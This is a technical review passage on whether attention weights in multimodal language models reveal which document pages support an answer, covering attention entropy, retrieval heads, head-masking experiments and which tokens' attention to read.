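Some attention may have little to do with any page's content. An attention sink, for example, is a token that draws a lot of attention whatever the question but contributes little content. *Structured Attention Matters to Multimodal LLMs in Document Understanding* (2025) examines 370 cases in which a model answered questions from images of the evidence pages. Attention was uneven and sensitive to the tokens at the images' boundaries, and some of it fell on blank areas. Choi and colleagues found that 36% of the patches on their pages were pure background.

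Sinks can raise or lower the entropy. Suppose half of all page attention goes to one boundary token on page 1 of the annual report, and the other half is spread evenly over the 20 pages. The effective number of pages drops from 20 to about 8, even though attention to the pages' content is even. Now suppose the half going to boundary tokens is split equally among the pages, and the other half follows the earlier pattern, with 60% on page 7. Page 7's share falls to 32.5%, and the effective number rises from 6.4 to almost 14. Subtracting the attention that each page receives with an empty question, as Tran and colleagues did for text passages, should remove some of this distortion.

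### Whether entropy predicts correct answers

Mann and colleagues tested the belief that focused attention makes an answer more trustworthy. They gave three open-weight models, with 3 to 7 billion parameters, questions about single images. For each answer they averaged the attention over heads and answer tokens, then calculated its entropy over the image's patches. Across 3,090 questions, most of them about counting, spatial relations or whether an object was present, the correlation between entropy and correctness was −0.012 (95% confidence interval −0.047 to 0.024).

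Combining several tasks can hide a relationship that exists within one of them, but the attention measures did no better than chance on the questions about whether an object was present. Their AUROC, the probability that a measure ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, was 0.50 for all three models.

Mann and colleagues examined individual LLaVA-1.5 answers. In about 15% of 100 sampled failures, attention was tightly focused on the relevant object even though the answer was wrong. In about 22% of correct cases, attention was scattered (entropy above 4.5 nats), mostly because the question concerned the whole scene, such as whether it was a rainy day. An entropy of 4.5 nats is equivalent to attention spread evenly over about 90 of LLaVA's 576 image patches, so some of the attention counted as scattered may have covered only a modest part of the image.

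Attention maps contain more information about correctness than their entropy does. A small neural network trained on the complete attention maps from all 32 layers of LLaVA-1.5 reached an AUROC of 0.725. It could use where the attention fell, which entropy doesn't measure. A classifier trained on the model's hidden states did much better, at 0.956.

These results don't directly measure how well entropy across pages would do. With a single image, page entropy is 0 for every question. For a document with several pages, the entropy over patches has two parts:

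H(patches) = H(pages) + Σᵢ pᵢ Hᵢ

Here Hᵢ is the entropy within page i. Mann and colleagues measured the within-page part, and Shi and colleagues measured the between-page part. If a model put all its attention on page 7 and spread it evenly over the page's 456 image tokens, the page entropy would be 0 and the patch entropy would be 6.1.

Patch entropy correlated only weakly with errors because the appropriate spread of attention depends on the question, and the same is true of pages. "How many charts are in the report?" needs more pages than "What was the operating margin in 2023?" A model can also find the right page and misread it. However, finding the right page among 50 similar ones is often harder than finding a dog in a photograph. If many wrong answers come from a failed search, page entropy might predict errors better than patch entropy did.

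The curves from Shi and colleagues compare layers and average the results over questions, so they don't show whether entropy is higher when the model answers a question wrongly, as it would have to be to serve as a warning signal. A fair test would compare entropy for right and wrong answers to single-page questions about documents of equal length.

Yang, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *DICA*, take a more favorable view of entropy as a warning, again using single images. They track the entropy over image tokens at each layer for each generated token. In LLaVA-1.5, it generally fell through the layers but sometimes jumped. During the jumps in the examples they examined, attention had moved to irrelevant parts of the image and the probability of the answer had become unstable. They suggest that a jump may come shortly before a hallucination, a statement the image does not support. They describe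 their measures as diagnostic indicators, not causal explanations.

When entropy passes 80% of its range, the method adjusts the model's hidden states using those from a second run with a neutral, descriptive prompt. It applies a separate correction when the image seems to have too little effect on the output. Together, the two corrections fixed 37.4% of the wrong answers on a test of whether objects were present, and made 1.5% of the right answers wrong. Removing the entropy-triggered correction reduced LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on one of the hardest sets from 83.2% to 81.4%.

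Even if a correction is useful, its trigger may not detect errors, because the same adjustment might help at other moments too. Some evidence suggests that the timing matters, since results on another benchmark were relatively poor when the thresholds were low, which lets the entropy trigger fire more often. The finding is also compatible with the near-zero correlation that Mann and colleagues report. They compared average entropy between questions, and that average varies with how much of the image a question concerns. Yang and colleagues compare entropy with its own range, which removes some of this variation. But in a long answer about a document, page entropy could jump just because the next phrase draws on several pages.

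Making attention more concentrated does not by itself improve answers, and the attention evidently also has to fall on the right documents. In the *BEE-RAG* experiments, one baseline multiplies the attention scores by a factor that grows with input length, which sharpens attention on whatever already had the highest scores. The average share of exactly correct answers across four question sets barely changed, from 28.7% to 28.8% for Qwen-2.5-7B and from 26.4% to 25.9% for Llama 3 8B. The method that Wang, Ren and colleagues propose also favors documents that the model itself rates as relevant, and it reached 31.4% and 30.2%, respectively.

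Guo and colleagues found more concentration in wrong answers than in right ones. They took 500 right and 500 wrong answers from each of three sets of text questions that require facts from several passages. For each answer, they built a graph of how strongly each token's internal representation contributed to others on the way to the output, then used PageRank, a measure of importance first developed for ranking web pages, to find the most central point. That point was more dominant in the wrong answers.

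This measure differs from attention entropy because the graph shows estimated contributions to the output instead of attention weights, and its central point may be a token in the question or answer instead of a passage. The result still makes sense for questions with evidence in several places, since a model that uses only one of two necessary pages will have low page entropy but miss the evidence on the other page.

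## Attention heads that find the evidence

The page scores described so far mostly add up attention over many heads, but only a small fraction of heads, called retrieval heads, consistently put much of their attention on the evidence. Ranking pages by the attention of retrieval heads alone works somewhat better than using every head, and switching these heads off ruins most of a model's answers about long documents. However, the experiments don't show that the weights of these heads reveal which page an answer came from.

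### Why averaging blurs the score

Suppose a model has 1,152 heads, of which 58 are retrieval heads. For the question about the 2023 operating margin, each retrieval head puts 10% of its attention on page 7 of the annual report and none on page 1. Each of the other 1,094 heads puts 1% on every page, whatever the question. Averaged over all the heads, page 7 gets 1.45% and page 1 gets 0.95%. Averaging shrinks page 7's lead from 10 percentage points among the retrieval heads to half a point.

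If the other heads favor page 1 and put 2% of their attention there, its average rises to 1.90% and overtakes page 7's, even though every retrieval head favors page 7. Averaging fails in this way when the other heads share a bias unrelated to the question, but it does little harm when they spread their attention evenly across the pages or their biases cancel out.

### How researchers detect retrieval heads

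Earlier work on text models looked for heads that attended to a word at the moment the model copied it into the answer. That test doesn't suit a chart or a photograph, which may contain no words to copy. Li and colleagues instead measure how much attention falls on evidence whose location they already know. The score of head h on example x is

Sₕ(x) = (1/|q|) Σₜ Σₑ Aₕ(t, e)

where t runs over the tokens of the question q, |q| is the number of those tokens, and e runs over the tokens of the labeled evidence. The inner sum is the attention that one question token gives to all the evidence, and the outer sum averages this over the question. If the question had only two tokens, "operating" and "margin", and the head gave the evidence 0.12 from one and 0.04 from the other, the score would be 0.08. Averaging over many examples then gives one score per head, after a correction for attention that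 the evidence would receive without a real question.

As in the page ranking described earlier, the attention comes from the question's tokens and not from the answer's.

The examples come from MM-NIAH, a test that hides one relevant item, the "needle", in a long sequence of web text and images. Li and colleagues used four kinds of needle:

- a sentence, such as "The beacon over the hill is a lighthouse"
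- the same kind of sentence turned into an image
- a picture pasted inside a larger picture, which the model has to match to one of several candidates
- a whole picture, where the model has to determine whether it appeared

They tested six models at five input lengths from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, with 20 examples per condition and the needle at six depths. Because they placed the needle themselves, they avoided the wrong page labels that affect real documents. They then kept the top 5% of heads (58 in Qwen3-VL-8B), a cutoff taken from earlier work on text models.

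Sun and colleagues use almost the same score and call the best heads CoRe heads, short for context-aware retrieval. Their labeled evidence comes from photographs and videos as well as documents.

In *VERA*, Pei, Li and colleagues (2026) turned text passages into page-like images and recorded where each supporting sentence appeared. They scored each attention head by how much attention it gave to this evidence, measured from a single generated token rather than from the question. A patch half covered by evidence contributed half its attention to the total. They then divided the total by the fraction of the image that the evidence covered, so that a head wouldn't score higher just because an example contained more evidence. If the evidence covers 2% of the image and receives 10% of a head's attention, the score is 5, or five times what even attention would give.

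A head can get a high score on any of these measures for the wrong reason. For example, a head that always attends to large images will score well if the evidence is usually in large images. *MULTATTNATTRIB* (2026), which describes a method for citing the text and images behind an answer, addresses this by running the model twice. The second run replaces the evidence with content from another document, cut or resized to fit the same space. A head's score is the drop in its attention to that space, multiplied by a factor that lowers the score of heads with evenly spread attention.

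Suppose a head's attention is 0.10 on a chart of operating margins and 0.09 on an unrelated chart in the same place. Its score before the multiplication is 0.01, so the method would rank it below a head whose attention falls from 0.10 to 0.02. The paper calls this causal mediation analysis. The swap is an intervention, but the method measures its effect on the head's attention, not on the model's answer. A head's attention could change greatly after the swap without affecting the answer.

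### How few heads hold the signal

To measure how concentrated the scores are, Li and colleagues sorted the heads from highest to lowest score and counted how many it took to reach half of the total positive score. It took between 4.4% and 10.2% of heads, depending on the model and the kind of needle, which is roughly 50 to 120 heads in a model with 1,152. If every head had the same score, it would take half of them.

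The remaining 90% or more of the heads account for the other half of the total, so although each contributes little, together they affect a pooled score as much as the top group does. Even the best heads may put most of their attention outside the evidence. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the highest score for finding a picture within a picture was just under 0.10, compared with 0.42 for finding a sentence. The median head scored about zero on the picture task.

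Pei and colleagues classed a head as a retrieval head if its score was above the midpoint between the lowest and highest scores in the model. Fewer than 1.65% of the heads in Qwen3-VL-8B qualified. This percentage depends heavily on the rule, since one very high score raises the midpoint and can exclude other heads.

On MMDocIR documents, Sun and colleagues found high-scoring heads in only a few parts of Qwen3-VL but in nearly every layer of InternVL3.5. In the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, the best heads clustered between about layers 44 and 56. A small set of heads may therefore represent retrieval better in some models than in others.

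Sun and colleagues also took the 5% of tokens that each head attended to most and checked how much of the evidence these tokens included. The top 50 to 100 heads together covered 70% to 80% of it. This supports specialization less than it may seem to, because 50 independent random selections of 5% of the tokens would cover about 92%. The heads evidently attended most to many of the same tokens.

### Whether the same heads work everywhere

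The set of retrieval heads changes with the length of the input. When Li and colleagues compared the top 5% of heads at 8,000 tokens with the top 5% at 128,000, only 60% of the heads for finding a picture within a picture were in both sets. The overlap was 70% for whole pictures, 71% for sentences and 76% for sentences turned into images. At 456 tokens per page, these lengths are about 18 and 280 pages, so heads detected on short reports may be a poor selection for long ones.

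Some of the turnover comes from the small number of examples. In Qwen3-VL-8B, two separate groups of 20 examples produced picture-retrieval sets that overlapped by 85% on average. Most of the heads they disagreed on were close to the 5% cutoff, and 94.4% of the heads in only one set still ranked in the top 7% for the other group. Sampling could therefore account for perhaps 15 of the 40 percentage points of overlap lost between the shortest and longest inputs, though the 60% overlap between those inputs is an average over six models rather than a result for Qwen3-VL-8B alone.

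The rest of the change seems to be real, because the heads found at different input lengths are also in different layers. In the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, the picture-retrieval heads found only at 8,000 tokens were at layer 33 on average, while those found only at 128,000 tokens were at layer 52. Li and colleagues suggest that picking out evidence in a longer input may require vectors that more layers have processed.

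Which heads find the evidence depends as much on the kind of evidence as on the length. On average, 51% of the heads in the top 5% for sentences were also in the top 5% for pictures, with a range from 18% to 64%. The average overlap was 79% when the sentences were compared with sentences turned into images. A printed page is an image of text, so the heads that find typed sentences are likely to be useful for its paragraphs, but a photograph or diagram on the same page may require different heads.

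This fits with the heads' origin in a text-only model. Qwen3-VL-8B was developed from Qwen3-8B, and 46 of its 58 best text-retrieval heads were already among the top 5% of heads in the earlier model. Most of them evidently still retrieve text after the model learned to process images.

*MULTATTNATTRIB* found similar overlap in a larger Qwen3-VL model. When the method chose heads by swapping the evidence, 11 of the 20 best heads for text were also among the 20 best for images. Choosing by the plain amount of attention reduced this to 7. The very best heads were more specialized, and a top head for text could be the worst for images.

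Two studies compared head rankings across datasets and found different levels of agreement. Sun and colleagues found rank correlations of 0.79 to 0.92 among photographs, videos and two sets of documents in the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL. About 30 heads, roughly half of those in the top 5% on each dataset, were in the top 5% on all four. Pei and colleagues report correlations above 0.44 between sets of questions about rendered text. A correlation of 0.44 is moderate, though they call it remarkably high, and many heads could still rank differently from one set to another. Attention from a single generated token may be noisier than an average over a whole question, which could explain part of the difference between the studies.

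Further training changes the scores too. After Pei and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B on 45,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from several passages, the average score of the top 5% of heads rose by about 25% on that dataset and by 90% on DocMath, a set of numerical questions not used in the training. Anyone who uses a fine-tuned model should therefore measure its heads again.

### Ranking pages with selected heads

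Li and colleagues ranked the pages of a real document by averaging the attention from the question's tokens to each page over a selected group of heads. The group combined the top 5% of heads from each of the four needle tasks, so it included heads suited to text and heads suited to pictures. None of the examples used to select the heads came from MMDocIR, the benchmark used to test the ranking.

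The table gives the percentage of questions for which an evidence page was among the top one, three or five pages. The figures are macro averages, which give each of the ten document types equal weight.

| Method | Top 1 | Top 3 | Top 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, selected heads | 64.7 | 83.8 | 88.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, all heads | 61.8 | 81.2 | 87.5 |
| Col-Phi3, best reported retriever | 57.0 | 76.3 | 82.2 |
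| Gemma 3 12B, selected heads | 51.8 | 73.4 | 80.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B, all heads without a sliding window | 49.4 | 71.0 | 78.6 |

Selecting heads adds 2.9 percentage points to Qwen's top-one result and 2.4 to Gemma's. The choice of model matters far more, since Gemma's selected heads score 12.9 points below Qwen's and also score below the purpose-built retriever. Qwen's result therefore doesn't guarantee that attention in another model will find the right page.

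Accuracy also depends on the type of document. Qwen's selected heads put an evidence page first for 72.3% of questions about laws but only 56.3% of questions about financial reports. Finding the exact paragraph, table or figure was harder, with the first choice correct 39.0% of the time. On that task, the best earlier method was more accurate than the selected heads for laws, news and government documents.

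Pei and colleagues used the attention heads they had identified to pick out individual patches of rendered text, and compared the heads with ColPali, a model trained to retrieve document pages. The top 20 heads achieved a higher F1 score than ColPali on all four question sets. On Qasper, which contains questions about scientific papers, the heads scored 42 out of 100 and ColPali scored 34. ColPali found a larger share of the evidence on two of the sets but also selected more irrelevant material.

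Keeping only the five heads whose attention had the lowest entropy lowered the F1 score on every set, from 42 to 23 on DocMath. The drop may not be due to entropy alone, because this also cut the number of heads from 20 to 5. Still, it suggests that choosing the heads with the most concentrated attention is a poor substitute for choosing those that have found evidence before.

### How many heads to use

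At one extreme, a method relies on a single head. In *Attention as Selector*, Zhu, Bao and colleagues (2026) present CAPS, a page retriever that first tunes a model on a small amount of contrastive data. Training on these pairs of relevant and irrelevant material widens the gap between their scores. CAPS then picks the most effective head and uses an adaptive filter to decide how many pages to keep. On four long-document benchmarks, it beat retrievers that compare separately computed vectors for the question and each page. It also improved the answers and needed less than 10% of the training data used by competing methods.

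Tuning an attention head makes sense for CAPS because it is designed to find pages. But the tuned head's attention is a trained relevance score, so it doesn't reliably show what the original model attended to.

*Reading Citations from Attention*, an anonymous paper on text models, also favors using a single head. Its selection rule scores a head higher for attending to the sentence that supports a statement, and lower for concentrating on any one sentence when nothing supports the statement. With Qwen2.5-7B, citations from the best head had an F1 score of 82.7. Averaging in more heads steadily lowered the score, to 81.2 with ten heads.

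That loss is small, and in other experiments using more heads did little or no harm. Pei and colleagues added the text selected by their heads to the model's input and varied the number of heads from 5 to 20. The F1 score of the answers rose from 32.3 to 34.4 on HotpotQA, which has long inputs, and fell from 36.4 to 35.5 on the shorter Qasper. *Attention Grounded Enhancement for Visual Document Retrieval* (2025), which uses attention maps to create training labels for a page retriever, averages attention over every layer. It cites earlier evidence that this works at least as well as carefully choosing one layer, because the best layer varies with the model and the task.

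For documents that mix text with charts and photographs, a group of heads seems safer than a single head. A single head chosen on text may perform badly on images, and the experiments suggest that averaging over a modest group lowers scores by a point or two at most.

### Citing the evidence for an answer

After ranking the pages, a method still needs a rule for how many to cite. *MULTATTNATTRIB* uses 90 labeled examples to choose its heads and then to set two thresholds, one for images and one for passages of text. For a new document, the method averages the attention that each image or passage receives and rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1. It cites everything above the relevant threshold, or the highest-scoring item if nothing qualifies, so it always cites something, even when the document contains no support for the answer.

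The paper compares these citations with ones that Qwen3-VL-30B and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 wrote when prompted to name their sources. The attention weights came from the same Qwen model. The table gives F1 scores out of 100 on 608 questions about 20 documents.

| Method | Text evidence | Image evidence | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention in Qwen3-VL-30B | 59.6 | 77.6 | 58.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B, prompted | 48.5 | 61.7 | 49.3 |
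| GPT-5.4, prompted | 59.6 | 73.2 | 51.1 |
| Attention, after a search step | 66.5 | 78.6 | 60.1 |
| GPT-5.4, best result after a search step | 88.8 | 76.3 | 66.3 |

Attention clearly beats prompting in the same model. It also takes 2.2 seconds per question instead of 15.7, because the model doesn't have to write out the citations. On whole documents, attention matches or beats GPT-5.4 in every column. When a separate search tool first narrows the document to a few passages and images, GPT-5.4 is far ahead on text and moderately ahead on mixed evidence, while attention keeps a small lead on images. OpenAI has since released stronger models.

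The test measures how well a method finds support for an answer, which is what a reader needs from a citation, but it doesn't measure which content a model relied on to produce the answer. The benchmark, not Qwen3-VL-30B, supplied the answers, and the attention came from the tokens of the question and the supplied answer. The model's attention therefore could not show which content had led to the answers. The scores also don't apply directly to whole pages, because the cited items were passages and separate images.

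### Switching the heads off

Head masking tests whether a model needs particular heads. Li and colleagues set the chosen heads' attention weights to zero, so those heads pass on no content from any token. They mask the heads during both prefill and decoding, because heads masked only during decoding could still gather evidence during prefill.

One experiment tested Qwen3-VL-8B with the combined set of retrieval heads masked, using versions of two document benchmarks with inputs of about 128,000 tokens. For comparison, it tested the model with randomly chosen heads masked instead.

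| Benchmark | No masking | Random heads masked | Retrieval heads masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLongBench-Doc | 48.2 | 32.2 | 5.7 |
| SlideVQA | 71.2 | 52.6 | 8.9 |

Masking the retrieval heads removes most of the model's ability to answer. The heads were identified on the needle tasks, so they weren't chosen to suit these questions. But masking random heads also removes a third of the MMLongBench-Doc score and a quarter of the SlideVQA score, so only the loss beyond that is evidence about retrieval heads in particular.

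Masking random heads may be too lenient a comparison, because some layers matter more than others. On the task of finding a picture within a picture, the model scored 55.0% with no masking, 35.7% with 58 random heads masked, 22.8% with 58 random heads masked in the same layers as the retrieval heads, and 0% with the retrieval heads themselves masked. Much of the damage evidently comes from masking any heads in those layers. The random heads in the document tests were not described as matched by layer, so the gap in the table may overstate how much more the retrieval heads matter than other heads.

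Masking more heads also lowered the score on MMLongBench-Doc. The model scored 23.3% with the top 1% of picture-retrieval heads masked (about a dozen), 10.0% with 5% masked, and 3.3% with 10% masked. At 10%, however, it got stuck repeating the same words or characters in 28.4% of its answers, compared with 6.4% at 5%. Masking that many heads damaged the model's ability to write as well as its ability to find evidence.

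The set of detected heads changes with input length, but masking the heads detected at one length also sharply reduced accuracy at another. Masking the heads detected at 8,000 tokens reduced accuracy on inputs of 100,000 tokens or more to 0% for pictures and 9.1% for sentences. Masking the heads detected at 128,000 tokens reduced both to 0% on short inputs. The two sets share most of their heads, which may explain much of this effect.

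Pei and colleagues masked only five heads in Qwen3-VL-8B and found a smaller drop. Over four question sets, masking the top retrieval heads lowered the F1 score by 4.10 points on average. Masking five random heads lowered it by 0.66, and masking five OCR heads, which earlier work had linked to recognizing text in images, lowered it by 0.45. (The paper's text swaps the last two figures, but its table has them in this order.)

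More than half of the drop came from Qasper, where the score fell from 28.4 to 18.8. On DocMath, the model scored only 3.5 to begin with, and masking random heads raised this to 4.2, so small changes there probably mean little. The result for OCR heads suggests that finding a passage and recognizing its letters depend on different heads. OCR heads may still be important, because they are more numerous and the others may compensate for losing five.

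Sun and colleagues also began by disabling five heads, less than 1% of the total, and found a much larger effect. On MMLongBench, a collection of long-input tasks, accuracy fell from 45.3% to 27.0% for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL and from 16.4% to 10.6% for LLaVA-OneVision. With 30 heads disabled, both models scored below 7%. Disabling the lowest-ranked heads reduced accuracy only slightly, and by less than disabling random heads did.

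They disable a head differently, by setting its scores to zero before the softmax step, which makes all its attention weights equal. The head then passes on an average of the content at every position instead of nothing. In the published pseudocode, the zeros also overwrite the mask that stops a token from attending to later ones. Some of the damage could therefore come from the unusual content the head adds, not just from the loss of its normal function. Even so, both ways of disabling the heads lead to the same broad conclusion.

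Sun and colleagues also tried the reverse. During prefill, they let a small share of heads attend to the whole input and restricted the others to a few initial tokens and a short window of nearby ones. On a benchmark of questions about long videos, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 64.8 with 4.3% of its heads unrestricted, compared with 65.8 normally, so long-range attention from a few heads was nearly enough during prefill. But all the heads regained full access during decoding, and the main results don't include a run with a random 4.3% left unrestricted.

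### What masking leaves open

These experiments establish that the model needs its retrieval heads, but not that the heads' attention weights show which page a given answer depended on.

The heads do more than choose among pages. Li and colleagues masked them on four benchmarks of visual reasoning, such as mathematics problems with a diagram, where there is no long document to search. Accuracy fell by an average of 24.3 points when the model answered directly and 38.8 when it reasoned step by step. In one thermodynamics problem, the masked model replied that it lacked enough information, although the prompt included the diagram. If the model needs these heads to read even a single image, failure to find the right page can't explain all of a drop in document scores.

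The MMLongBench-Doc result supports the same conclusion. About a fifth of the questions in the original benchmark have no answer in the document, and the correct response is to say so. If the proportion is similar in the version used here, a model that gave this response every time would score about 20%. The masked model scored 5.7%, so it must often have invented an answer or produced unusable output instead of responding that it found no answer.

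Li and colleagues avoided some of these problems with a more precise intervention. In the 58 retrieval heads, they blocked only the attention from the question and answer tokens to the needle. Accuracy fell from 100% to 20.6% for sentences and from 55% to 0% for pictures. This is the best evidence that information travels from the needle to the answer through these heads. However, the intervention required knowing where the needle was. Each input also contained only one needle, so the model could not get the fact from a second copy.

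Real documents often give the same evidence on more than one page. Suppose the retrieval heads put 60% of their page attention on page 7 of the annual report and 15% on page 2, where the chairman's letter repeats the 12.4% margin. Masking the heads cuts off both pages at once, so the model would fail whether it had taken the figure from page 7, page 2 or both. Blocking the heads' attention to one page at a time could help distinguish these cases.

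Researchers choose these heads for their attention to labeled evidence. High attention to evidence pages therefore follows from the selection, and doesn't independently show that the model used those pages to produce its answer.

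## Which token's attention to read

Each attention weight measures how much one token attends to another, so a page's score depends on which token's attention is measured as well as on which heads are used. A model answering the question about the 2023 operating margin could get the figure from page 7 while it processes the question, at the last token of the input, as it writes "12", or partway through several paragraphs of reasoning. A score computed at only one of these points can miss a page that the model read at another.

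### When a model can read a page

During prefill, the question tokens and the last input token, usually a formatting marker after the question, all attend to the pages. The last input token's final vector determines the first answer token. The model then takes that answer token as input, and the token's final vector determines the second. The attention used to produce an answer token is therefore the attention from the position just before it.

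It is easy to read the weights one step late. "The attention of the first answer token" can mean either the weights used to produce the token or the weights computed at the next step, when the token is the input. Only the weights used to produce the token can have affected the choice of that token. *Attending to Multimodal Generation One Token at a Time* (Gupta, Gandhi and Tapaswi, 2026) found that attention to a photograph was high when a model produced the word "strawberry" and stayed high at the next step, when "strawberry" was the input.

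Existing methods read attention at different moments:

| Method | Where the attention starts |
|---|---|
| Page ranking by Li and colleagues | Every token of the question, averaged |
| Citations in *MULTATTNATTRIB* | The question and a supplied answer |
| Token removal by Choi and colleagues | The last token of the input |
| Evidence search by Pei and colleagues, ordinary models | The position that produces the first output token |
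| Page shares by Shi and colleagues | One generated token |
| Patch entropy by Mann and colleagues | All answer tokens, averaged |
| Evidence search by Pei and colleagues, reasoning models | The first uncertain point in the output |

The model computes attention from the question's tokens before it generates an answer. If it reports a margin of 12.4% on one run and 11.8% on another, a score based on that attention is the same for both runs and can't explain the difference. If an answer gives both the margin and the number of employees, the score also can't show which page supplied which figure. Attention from the answer's own tokens could in principle do both, but those tokens may receive a page's content without attending to the page itself.

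### How the question carries a page's content forward

In *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024) traced this route in four LLaVA models. The questions were about photographs, and the models had answered them correctly in a word or short phrase. At chosen layers, the researchers blocked attention between two groups of tokens, such as the image and the question, and measured how far the probability of the answer fell. A large fall meant that the blocked connection had carried information the model needed.

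They found that general information about the image entered the question's tokens in the lower layers. Information about the objects the question asked about followed in the middle layers. In the higher layers, the combined information moved from the question to the last position, which produces the answer.

If a document model works in the same way, the operating margin travels like this:

**table on page 7 → "margin" in the question → last input token → "12"**

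1. In the lower layers, the question's tokens take in general information from the pages.
2. In the middle layers, "margin" attends to the patch on page 7 that holds the figure, and the figure enters the vector for "margin".
3. In the higher layers, the last input token attends to "margin" and picks up the figure.
4. The model writes "12".

The last two steps don't require any attention to page 7. Suppose the position that produces "12" puts only 0.03 of its attention on the pages, with 0.018 on page 2, 0.006 on page 7 and 0.006 on the rest. Page 2 then has a page attention share of 60% and page 7 has 20%, although "12" came from page 7. The small total is the only sign that these shares may be misleading. *Back to the Question* (2026) keeps such totals visible by dividing the last position's attention among the images, the question, the markers between images and the other parts of the input.

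A question placed before the pages couldn't carry this information, but an instruction or formatting marker after them could still pass on their content.

Generated tokens can get much of their information about an image indirectly, through the tokens of the request. In *What's in the Image?*, Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024) asked InternVL2-76B to describe 80 photographs. The request tokens made up less than 5% of the sequence but received over 60% of the attention from the generated tokens. When the researchers blocked all attention from the generated tokens to the image, the model still named many of the right objects. The new descriptions had an F1 score of 0.4 when compared with the originals. The practical maximum was about 0.8, because the language model that did the scoring didn't always match objects consistently.

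Blocking attention from the request tokens to the image reduced the score to zero, even though the generated tokens could still attend to every patch. This suggests that the generated tokens' direct attention to the image is of little use unless the request tokens already contain some information from it. The result doesn't measure how much image information the request tokens normally carry, because the output was no longer meaningful.

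Kaduri and colleagues also found that words for particular objects and their attributes attended strongly to the matching parts of the image. Attending directly to the image evidently supplies details that the request's tokens don't hold. A figure such as 12.4% is a fine detail, so the answer's tokens may need to attend to page 7 to state it more than they would need to attend to a photograph to identify a dog.

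Sometimes both routes can supply the same fact. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) examines a task in which a model lists the panels of an image that match a shape named in the question. Blocking attention from the shape word to the image left the first answer unchanged in 67.2% of cases, because the colon just before the answer could still attend to the image. Blocking the colon's attention to the image instead left the answer unchanged in 99.4% of cases. A token can therefore attend directly to the image without the answer depending on it.

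Short answers seem to depend less than long ones on continued access to the image. *Do Vision Language Models Need to Process Image Tokens?* (2026) found that removing all image tokens after a chosen layer lowered performance on one-token answers, and lowered it much more on longer ones. Page attention from the answer's tokens may therefore be more informative when the answer is a paragraph about a company's finances than when it is a single number.

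*Read Together, Answer Apart* (2026) reports that when a conversation includes several questions about a scene, the tokens of earlier questions pass visual information to later ones during prefill, which helps locate the later questions' targets. The analysis covers 14 models, including several versions of Qwen3-VL. If a user asks about revenue and then about the margin, the second question may get part of what it needs from the first. Neither the second question's attention to the pages nor its answer's would then show all the pages involved.

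### Masking heads during decoding alone

The best evidence on when retrieval heads matter in long inputs comes from needle tests by Li and colleagues. Masking the heads during both prefill and decoding hurt performance far more than masking them during decoding alone. If the heads mattered only while the model wrote the answer, masking them during prefill too should have made little difference. The paper plots both results, averaged over the same input lengths and needle positions, but doesn't give the values.

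However, the extra damage may not all come from the question's tokens. Masking during prefill also changes how the tokens of the long input attend to one another. And because the last input token produces the first answer token, masking that starts with decoding may be too late to affect that first token. If the answer is a single token, such as the letter of a matching picture, the model would already have chosen it. Some of the gap between the conditions could therefore arise because the model reads evidence at the last input token, not at the words of the question.

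A design in *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (2026) could separate these possibilities. It separately controls the question's and the answer's access to the image, and it can start blocking after a chosen number of answer tokens. Applying it to one page at a time would show whether information from page 7 reached the answer through the question, through direct attention, or both.

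### Following attention through a longer answer

In a longer answer, the tokens whose attention is useful to read may be several words apart. Gupta and colleagues tracked attention at every generated token in four open-weight models from the LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2.5-VL families. Their main task paired a photograph of a fruit with an unrelated arithmetic puzzle, and the model had to name the fruit and then answer the puzzle in a fixed format.

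At each step of the answer, the researchers averaged attention over all layers and heads and summed it separately for the image, the puzzle, the instruction and the words already written. They then subtracted each part's average over the whole dataset, which left the rises and falls during an answer.

Attention to the image peaked at the name of the fruit, and attention to the puzzle peaked at the number. When the instruction asked for the answers in the opposite order, the peaks swapped places. Attention to the instruction was higher at the start and again as the models moved to the second task. Attention to their own earlier words kept growing. On ChartQA, a set of questions about charts, the larger LLaVA model's attention returned to the chart for each of two answers.

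Gupta and colleagues then blocked attention to the image in two ways to see whether the peaks mattered. "Lazy" blocking stops only the current position from attending to the image, so that position can still get image content from the question or from earlier words. "Total" blocking also cuts off every position between the image and the current one. The table gives the percentage of fruits that each model named correctly.

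| Blocking | LLaVA 0.5B | LLaVA 7B | Qwen 3B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.1 | 64.9 | 64.8 | 65.3 |
| Lazy, at the fruit's name | 6.4 | 33.4 | 36.1 | 46.7 |
| Total, at the fruit's name | 31.1 | 15.0 | 37.3 | 28.5 |
| Total, at the words before the name | 69.1 | 70.9 | 65.5 | 69.5 |

In both 7-billion-parameter models, accuracy was about 18 points higher under lazy blocking than under total blocking, which suggests that other tokens had passed on some of the image's content. But the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model did about equally well under both, and the smallest model did much worse under lazy blocking than under total blocking because more of its answers denied that there was a fruit or used a noun from the puzzle.

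Accuracy stayed above zero under total blocking because the models still gave answers. The larger LLaVA model often guessed apple or banana. The smallest model gave answers such as "fruit in the image is money". The Qwen models sometimes denied that the image showed a fruit, or corrected themselves later in the sentence, once blocking had ended. A document model that loses access to page 7 might likewise give a plausible margin or a number from the question, so a fluent answer isn't evidence that it read the page.

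Blocking attention during the introductory words did no harm. Similarly, when the model writes "The operating margin in 2023 was 12.4%", it may not need anything from page 7 until it reaches the figure. This is a reason to read page attention only at the positions that produce the figure.

Other kinds of blocking damaged different parts of the answer. When the larger LLaVA model could not attend to the instruction between the two tasks, it still named the fruit, but the share of responses that attempted to answer the puzzle fell from 83.9% to 0.2%. When it could not attend to its own earlier words, it got stuck repeating itself, and fruit accuracy fell from 64.9% to 16.3%. The model rarely solved the puzzle even without blocking.

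In one example, the same model gave about 30% of its attention to the first token of the input. Blocking that token throughout the task raised fruit accuracy to 71.1%, so the large weight was not necessary for the answer.

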